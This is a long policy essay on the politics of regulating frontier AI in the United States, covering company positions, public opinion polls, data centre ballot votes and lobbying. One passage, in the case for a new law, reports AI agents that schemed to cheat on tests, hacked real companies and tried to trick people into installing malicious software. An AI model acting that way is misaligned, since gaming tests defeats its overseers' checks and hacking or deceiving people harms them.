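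Anthropic has asked for more regulation than its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in an essay shortly before the employees' letter of July, according to SmarterX. In 2023, Microsoft suggested licences for highly capable models. It was not among the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026.

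The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a more direct comparison because every developer had to decide in 2025 whether to sign the same text. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

| Company | Position on American rules | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Regulate uses; one federal law in place of state laws | Not a developer |
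| OpenAI | Governments should set the rules; opposed approval before release in 2025 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Mandatory assessments and a power to block risky training | Signed |
| Google | A standards body for advanced AI | Signed, with stated concerns |
| Meta | Funds political groups against stricter state laws; joined the voluntary accord | Refused |
| Microsoft | Proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023 | Signed |

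By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis roughly agreed about regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier now accepted third-party testing. But most of the real disagreement about regulation is about who acts on a bad result. The developer could decide whether to hold the model back, an industry body could withhold its approval, or a regulator could forbid the release.

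### The employees' letter and the calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not say what those tools should be.

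The letter's signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that it did not ask for an immediate pause. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics called the letter naive about China and saw it as an attempt by leading companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

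Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

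In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, however sincere its leaders might be.

These statements are good evidence that many people inside the companies take the risks seriously, but weaker evidence of what the companies would give up. Saying that everybody should slow down together commits a company to little until somebody proposes a way to enforce it.

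### The case against a new law

Opponents often begin with competition from China. Advanced AI could give the leading country a lasting military and economic advantage, and an American law mainly restrains companies that operate in the United States. If those companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on, dangerous models will still be built, but in a country where American voters and courts have no say. A White House official put it more bluntly in August, telling Axios that Democrats wanted to weaken America's "competitive edge over China". Some supporters of regulation share the worry, including Amodei, who wrote that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

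This argument is stronger against rules that cause more delay. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but need not postpone a model. Amodei's November proposals, however, include a compulsory delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build its successor. If the United States led China by six months and China did not wait, one 90-day delay would halve that lead.

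Supporters reply that this is why the employees asked for an international effort. They can also point out that China already regulates AI, and since August 2023 has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. But those rules mostly control content, so they give little evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on training frontier models.

Differing state laws burden developers even when each law is reasonable. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. California, for example, generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them three. States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

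The burden of complying with different state laws looks modest so far for frontier developers. The three state laws are similar, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by keeping to the shorter one. The complaint is more convincing from a small business that uses AI in hiring and faces a different definition of discrimination in each state. In either case, the complaint is an argument for one national standard, which could be strict or lenient.

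A more general objection is that legislators write rules for new technology too early. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed rules require, and that slow procedures make agency rules hard to update, a problem lawyers call ossification. In Dickinson's view, courts can instead apply old principles of fraud, defamation and negligence to new products case by case. Dickinson would still allow new legislation if it were rare, modest and general.

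Many legal thresholds for AI models predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that those thresholds would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier, and prefers to regulate the company rather than the model.

Ball nevertheless disagrees with Dickinson about whether existing law is enough. Ball thinks that society has a legitimate interest in safeguards at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. The alternative Ball proposes would work as follows:

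1. The government authorises and oversees several private bodies, which compete with one another.
2. A developer may choose to join one of them.
3. The body checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
4. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model can no longer sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates victims of civil wrongs.

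Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer facing a 1% annual chance of a $5 billion judgment should join, because its expected cost from lawsuits is $50 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected cost is $5 million and the developer should stay out. The plan is therefore weakest where courts seldom hold developers responsible for what customers do. It also has to prevent private bodies from competing for clients by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against that, but credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. They were also paid by the clients they assessed, and they gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008.

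The main reply to Dickinson is that suing after the harm works only when the injury is limited, the victim can prove who caused it, and the company can pay. A very large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic might meet none of those conditions. Dickinson's history includes panics over magazines and elevators, but the history of technology also includes the thalidomide disaster, and it is hard to know in advance which AI will resemble.

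Opponents also argue that regulation favours large companies. A $10 million compliance programme costs 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar pattern after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU users and were more likely to drop small ones, which made the supplier market about 17% more concentrated.

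A revenue test like New York's largely avoids this problem. But Ball warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will come to cover smaller companies as technology advances. The largest companies may also influence the rules, which both Dickinson and many people on the left fear.

### The case for a new law

Supporters mainly argue that some harms would be too large to repair. A developer that spends less on safety keeps the savings, while other people bear most of the damage from an accident. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They cited agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They argued that much of the digital infrastructure society runs on was at risk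 if researchers could not reliably prevent such behaviour.

Sceptics can answer that none of these incidents was a catastrophe, and that California's law was already in force when they happened. Supporters see that timing as a reason for stronger rules, because the law mostly requires plans and reports and gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous test. The incidents are strong evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence about how likely a disaster is or which rule would prevent one.

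The argument against relying on voluntary commitments starts with competition. Suppose two developers can each be careful or race ahead. The numbers below are the first developer's gains.

| First developer's choice | Other developer is careful | Other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A developer scores one point more by racing, whatever the other developer does. If both race for this reason, each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. A penalty of more than one point for racing makes care the better choice for both, but a promise without a penalty doesn't change the scores.

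Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applied similar reasoning to Amodei's proposals. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank supervision works only because serious government penalties back it up.

Defenders of voluntary commitments can say that the table leaves out reputation. Developers deal with the same customers, employees and rivals year after year, so breaking a promise hurts them later. This pressure works best on promises outsiders can check, and least well on promises about what happens inside a company before release. National laws are limited in a similar way, because their penalties may not reach a developer that neither operates nor sells in the country.

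Harm to children and consumers is easier to show than the risk of catastrophe. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Supporters of regulation see such cases as a reason to impose duties before a product reaches children, while Dickinson's side can see them as proof that people can already sue over such harm.

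Child-safety groups also disagree about the remedy. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want a legal duty of care and checks on users' ages, according to Gage. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that age checks would put an identity checkpoint on the internet. Neither a duty of care nor age checks would do much about a frontier model that escapes its developer's control, so a chatbot law for children and a frontier safety law are only partial substitutes.

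The AI populists mainly object to the power of AI companies. A few companies control systems that other businesses and governments increasingly depend on, and voters cannot remove those companies' executives. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, add that AI firms often concentrate the gains among a few owners while weakening workers' bargaining power.

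Regulation can concentrate power too. Strict licensing may shut out new competitors and let officials control what a model may do. The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. They spread power more widely, but a developer cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous. The AI Daily Brief reported that nearly every major technology company had urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI days before the employees' letter appeared. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though some of its critics suspect otherwise.

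Many other people join the contest because they are worried about jobs. Hazra and colleagues cite research that found a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release, and a 17% fall for image creation after image generators arrived. Those figures, published in 2024, cover online freelance work, and the evidence for whole economies is mixed. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would not prevent large job losses. Hazra and colleagues recommend support for displaced workers and payment for the creative work that companies use to train their models.

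### How parties divide in other countries

Legislators elsewhere mostly talk about helping the economy adopt AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. It used language models to find the speeches about AI and work, and to classify what speakers thought AI meant for workers and what they wanted done about it. Even in 2026, speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total.

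| Response to AI at work | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for workers | 2.3% |

Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. Social democrats saw it about equally as a threat and an opportunity but still leaned towards adoption. Greens split evenly between adoption and regulation, and only the radical left prioritised restriction.

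The radical right sided with the mainstream right, even though earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. The MAGA populists' campaign against AI companies therefore looks unusual by international standards. The comparison is imperfect because Chueri and Törnberg studied speeches about work, and a party that welcomes AI in offices could still want strict tests for frontier models.

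Among parties of the same family, those in government were more likely to call AI an opportunity and favour its adoption, while those in opposition tended to call it a threat and favour regulation. A party that demands strict rules in opposition may therefore ask for weaker ones once it is in government.

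## What do voters want, and when does it matter?

Most Americans want the government to regulate advanced AI, but very few choose a candidate over the issue. A member of Congress can therefore vote against the majority's view and lose little support. Political scientists distinguish preference, which is the side a voter takes, from salience, which is how much weight the voter gives the issue. Polls on AI show largely similar results for preference, but measures of salience from polls taken around the November 2026 election ranged from 1% to 56%, depending on the question.

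### What people say they want

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. By then the public had heard about the summer's agent incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

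Democrats and Republicans agree more about rules for AI than about how fast it should be developed. In 2025 Gallup asked adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer. The wording may still have increased the share who said yes, because "maintain" implies that the rules already exist and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of data security.

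A more even-handed question produced a smaller majority. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far.

Specific rules are also popular. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026), a poll of 1,690 adults by the survey firm Verasight, found that 89% favoured making companies disclose their safety-test results, the same share favoured independent review before deployment, and 80% favoured a federal power to block a risky system.

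People agree much less about who should be in charge. In Gallup's survey, 54% wanted the government to make the rules and 53% wanted companies to make a shared set together (respondents could choose both), so supporters of a federal regulator and of an industry standards body could each cite it. Respondents had a clearer preference about who should do the testing, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Verasight found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

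Polls from advocates need to be read with more care. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. But the description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users. Few serious opponents of regulation hold that position. Most would leave developers liable under existing law for harm they cause, and a poll that offered that alternative would probably have found a narrower gap. The direction of the result is still believable, since pollsters with no stake in the outcome also found large majorities.

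### What happens when a question names a cost

Regulation might slow innovation or help China catch up, so a fair test of support should mention those risks. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Of these, 91% called it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a December 2025 Fox News poll that mentioned China, registered voters still preferred caution by about four to one (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

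| Poll | The choice | For caution | For speed, or against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules though AI develops more slowly, or develop quickly with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |

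Opposition was about twice as high when the question named China. Mentioning a rival may explain the difference, but so may the fact that almost everybody in the Fox poll picked a side, while 11% in Gallup's were unsure. Only an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to different wordings could separate the two explanations.

None of these questions specified how large the tradeoff would be. "More slowly" could mean two weeks or ten years. Asking about Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days, with China continuing development, would be a harder test. Gallup also found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people who chose safety also want the United States to lead.

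Support falls as the proposed measures become more drastic. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the AI Policy Institute poll, voters chose mandatory standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

Another approach is to let people hear the arguments before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did this with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals then before Congress. This suggests that people can hear the case against regulation and still support it. The result is weaker evidence about how people would respond to a real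 campaign, in which one side may pay for many more advertisements than the other.

Randomised experiments on messages about AI have mostly measured worry, which is only loosely connected with support for a law. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which was higher throughout. This offers some reassurance to the ethics researchers who objected to the 2023 pause letter, though legislators have limited time and may still neglect one problem for another.

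### How much the issue weighs

A majority can lose to a minority that cares more about the issue. In a hypothetical district with 100,000 voters, 80,000 favour an AI safety law and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the law, a legislator would lose 800 votes by opposing it and 2,000 by supporting it, so opposing it is the safer choice.

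It is uncertain how many real voters behave like this. After the election, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But Gage reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres (the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models) a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll with a figure close to Cygnal's, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives two figures between Cygnal's and the exit poll's.

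| Poll | What voters said about the issue | Issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | It drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Extremely important to their vote | Data centre construction | 30% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues in their vote | AI | 35% |
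| NBC exit poll, November | A crucial or major factor | AI and data centres | 56% |

More voters cite AI when they can cite other issues too. A voter asked to name the single most important issue has to rank AI above everything else. In the exit poll, a voter could call AI a major factor and say the same of several other issues. In a separate Associated Press poll, about half of voters called the cost of living crucial to their choice and about half said so of government corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

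Polls leave little doubt that the economy was voters' top issue. In the October AP-NORC poll, 85% of adults put the economy among their most important issues, compared with 35% for AI. Pew found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The NBC exit poll also found that voters were most concerned with economics (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

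The exit poll shows that most voters recognised the issue and were willing to say it mattered. Hardly anybody would have said so in 2024. But calling an issue a factor doesn't mean it changed a vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

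It is also unclear how much of the 56% concerns AI itself. Gage describes the question as covering "AI and data centers", while Reason and CBS News refer to "AI data centers". If voters were judging the buildings, many were probably thinking about their electricity bills. Reason argues that this makes the issue more important, because anger about data centres adds to anger about prices. That is a good argument about data centres, but it doesn't show that voters were weighing safety tests for frontier models.

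### The data centre votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 of the 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them, according to Mills. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that covered data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

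These results are stronger evidence than a poll because the votes had consequences. But the places that voted were not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a developer has proposed a project or residents have already organised against one.

National polls also find opposition, though its size depends on whether respondents can choose "neutral". Quinnipiac found 72% against an AI data centre in their community and 21% in favour. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, also found 21% in favour, but only 49% against, because 30% said they were neutral. Much of the difference probably comes from people who don't feel strongly and would have chosen "neutral" in the Quinnipiac poll if they could, though opinion may also have hardened between the two surveys.

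Opposing a nearby data center is different from supporting rules on frontier models. Residents worry about electricity prices, water and the local environment, and a company can meet those objections by building in another county, where it would train the same model with the same dangers. A town can refuse permission for a data center, but it can't require a developer to test for dangerous abilities. People can also reasonably hold either view, both or neither. A construction worker, for example, might want the job of building the data center and also want strict testing of the models.

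Two popular opinions can overlap widely without forming one movement. By Quinnipiac's figures, 72% oppose a local data centre and 86% support safety standards, so at least 58% must hold both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 62% would hold both (0.72 × 0.86), so a large overlap is not evidence that one view leads to the other.

Opposition to data centres may still be connected to demand for frontier AI rules. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes them as a "convenient proxy" for larger disputes, including inequality and the power of technology billionaires. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, thought that local opposition might grow into a national movement,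 and urged campaigners to organise around issues beyond data centres. The November results show that local opposition has grown a great deal, but there is still little evidence that it has turned into demand for frontier rules.

The two sides disagree about whether the election results show a national mandate. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. AP-NORC's September poll of all adults found almost no advantage on AI in general, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry group Chamber of Progress, as saying the election gave "little evidence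 of a voter mandate" for a crackdown. He pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data centre bans won more often than those who supported them. That comparison is weak, because candidates in safe and competitive states may have chosen different positions. But he is right that a wave against an unpopular president is a poor measure of opinion on AI.

### When opinion changes policy

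Strong public support does not guarantee a law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the study of unequal influence mentioned earlier, Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated what Americans with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile wanted on each proposal, and recorded where major interest groups stood. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

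Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion seemed to matter when considered alone, but its effect almost vanished once they accounted for the affluent and interest groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect on adoption was 0.03 for middle-income citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, which is roughly the level of support for AI safety rules, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

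Other researchers have challenged the conclusion that ordinary citizens have almost no influence. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that the method tends to underestimate their effect, partly because their opinions are so similar to those of the affluent. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and rich people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Gilens and Page can answer that getting what you want because richer people want it too is not the same as having influence. The finding that holds up best is that large majorities often fail to get the changes they want, which fits the advantage of the status quo described earlier.

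Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) helps explain when business lobbying succeeds. It examines conflicts over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. When voters paid little attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted because they knew more than legislators about a technical subject, could afford to lobby, and benefited from politicians' habit of deferring to business expertise. These advantages shrank when the issue drew public attention, because politicians then had to worry about voters and could gain by opposing business.

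In AI policy, the contest over data centres draws the most public attention. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, said in Newsweek's webinar that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He thought they were responding to public resistance, but he had not seen their private polling. The unpublished White House framework for testing models is much closer to quiet politics.

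Frontier safety laws fall somewhere between. The public knows about the dangers, but hardly anybody outside the field follows whether a bill lets a regulator block a release or merely receive a report. A scandal may force Congress to act, but specialists and companies still settle those details. Politicians can also respond to public anger by acting on the issue voters notice most. A legislator who votes to restrict data centres or hold down electricity bills can tell voters they have stood up to the AI industry without placing any new duties on frontier developers.

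## How does lobbying shape AI bills and rules?

Lobbyists can have the most influence on issues the public pays little attention to, such as the details of frontier AI bills. Much of their work between elections is giving legislators and officials things they need, such as draft wording, facts and warnings about who will object.

### What lobbyists do

Lobbyists often give legislators finished bill text. Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill in Congress in 2026, but the practice is much older than AI lobbying. USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found in 2019 that over eight years, state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them had become law. Both companies and campaign groups write model bills. Using one saves a legislator with a small staff weeks of work and lets the company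 or group that wrote it set the starting point for negotiations.

Technical information is just as useful to an office without engineers. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a developer knows better than almost anybody what a safety test costs or whether a compute threshold would cover its next model. This information can be accurate but one-sided. For example, a company may explain why a rule is hard to follow without mentioning an easier way to achieve the same aim.

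Once a bill is moving, lobbyists try to amend it. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta tried to add wording to the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and the allegation is its own account of private negotiations.

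A case from the EU is better documented. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The draft that the European Parliament later approved left out earlier wording that could have put all general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. OpenAI was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time. The Parliament's draft still placed some duties on developers of general-purpose models.

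Companies can also threaten to leave. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later said it had no plans to go. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill covered developers doing business in California wherever they were based, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters. A threat to stop selling is more serious, but a company that carries it out loses its customers there. Meta carried out a threat of this kind in Canada in 2023, when it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram instead of paying publishers under a new law, though it gave up only that feature and kept the rest of its business there.

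Trade associations let companies lobby together even when they disagree on other issues. OpenAI and Anthropic have wanted different rules for frontier models, but both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. Companies also fund academic research and sponsor conferences, which can influence what experts study years before anyone drafts a bill.

### Who lobbies and what they spend

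*Generative Influence*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 1,024 organisations that reported federal lobbying on AI in 2025, up from 304 in 2022 (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). These organisations employed 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all those registered. The count includes any organisation whose filings mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once, so it covers hospitals, retailers and film companies, many of which have no interest in frontier safety.

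The table combines Issue One's spending figures with Public Citizen's count of lobbyists.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Lobbyists reporting AI work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | 55 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | 45 |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | 63 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | 28 or fewer |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | 28 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | 28 or fewer |
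| Andreessen Horowitz | Not in Issue One's count | 42 |

These sums cover lobbying on every subject. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and trade, so its $6 million does not mean it spent three times as much as Anthropic on AI.

The newer companies account for much of the growth. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, more than four times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's spending rose only slightly, from $5.8 million in July to September 2025 to $5.9 million in the same months of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

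POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must have counted differently. For example, one may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report to the totals that the companies report themselves, so the upward trend is safer to rely on than either total.

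Neither Public Citizen nor Issue One gives a spending total for groups that favour regulation. The nearest figure is Public Citizen's breakdown of 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings, in which a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Corporations and their trade groups had 82% of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients had 18%. This shows how unequal access to professional lobbyists is, but it doesn't separate supporters of regulation from opponents, since a university, for example, may be lobbying for research money.

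Some corporate money also supports regulation. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying and listed AI safety standards among the subjects in its filings. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic also lobbied on export controls, where stricter American rules would hurt its Chinese competitors more than Anthropic.

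### What disclosure leaves out

A federal lobbying report lists the client, the lobbyists, the total spent, the subjects and the parts of government they contacted. It doesn't have to include the client's position, so companies on opposite sides of a bill can file identical descriptions. It also omits any draft text or arguments that the lobbyists gave to an office.

Many activities don't count as lobbying. Someone who spends less than 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months doesn't have to register. Written answers to an official's request for specific information, testimony to a committee and participation in a federal advisory committee don't count as lobbying contacts. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen have seats on a White House advisory council, according to Issue One. Grants to researchers, advertising aimed at the public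 and donations to super PACs don't appear as lobbying either.

Vague descriptions in lobbying reports also hide some AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may have been discussing data centres, and a search for AI terms would miss it. They also found data centre companies seeking influence through meetings that federal energy regulators hold with industry, which do not appear in lobbying data. States keep separate registers with their own rules, so federal totals exclude lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where frontier laws have passed.

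### Who brings evidence to regulators

Lobbying of agencies leaves a better public record. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments on questions they may act on later. According to the theory of information capture, companies can gain control of this process by submitting so much technical material that nobody else can keep up.

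*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The researchers removed duplicates, form letters and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments and checked its accuracy against hand-annotated documents. The table shows how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of equal length.

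| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their associations. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when cited, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

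More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture, and that the greater risk comes from a few organisations that keep submitting their own evidence.

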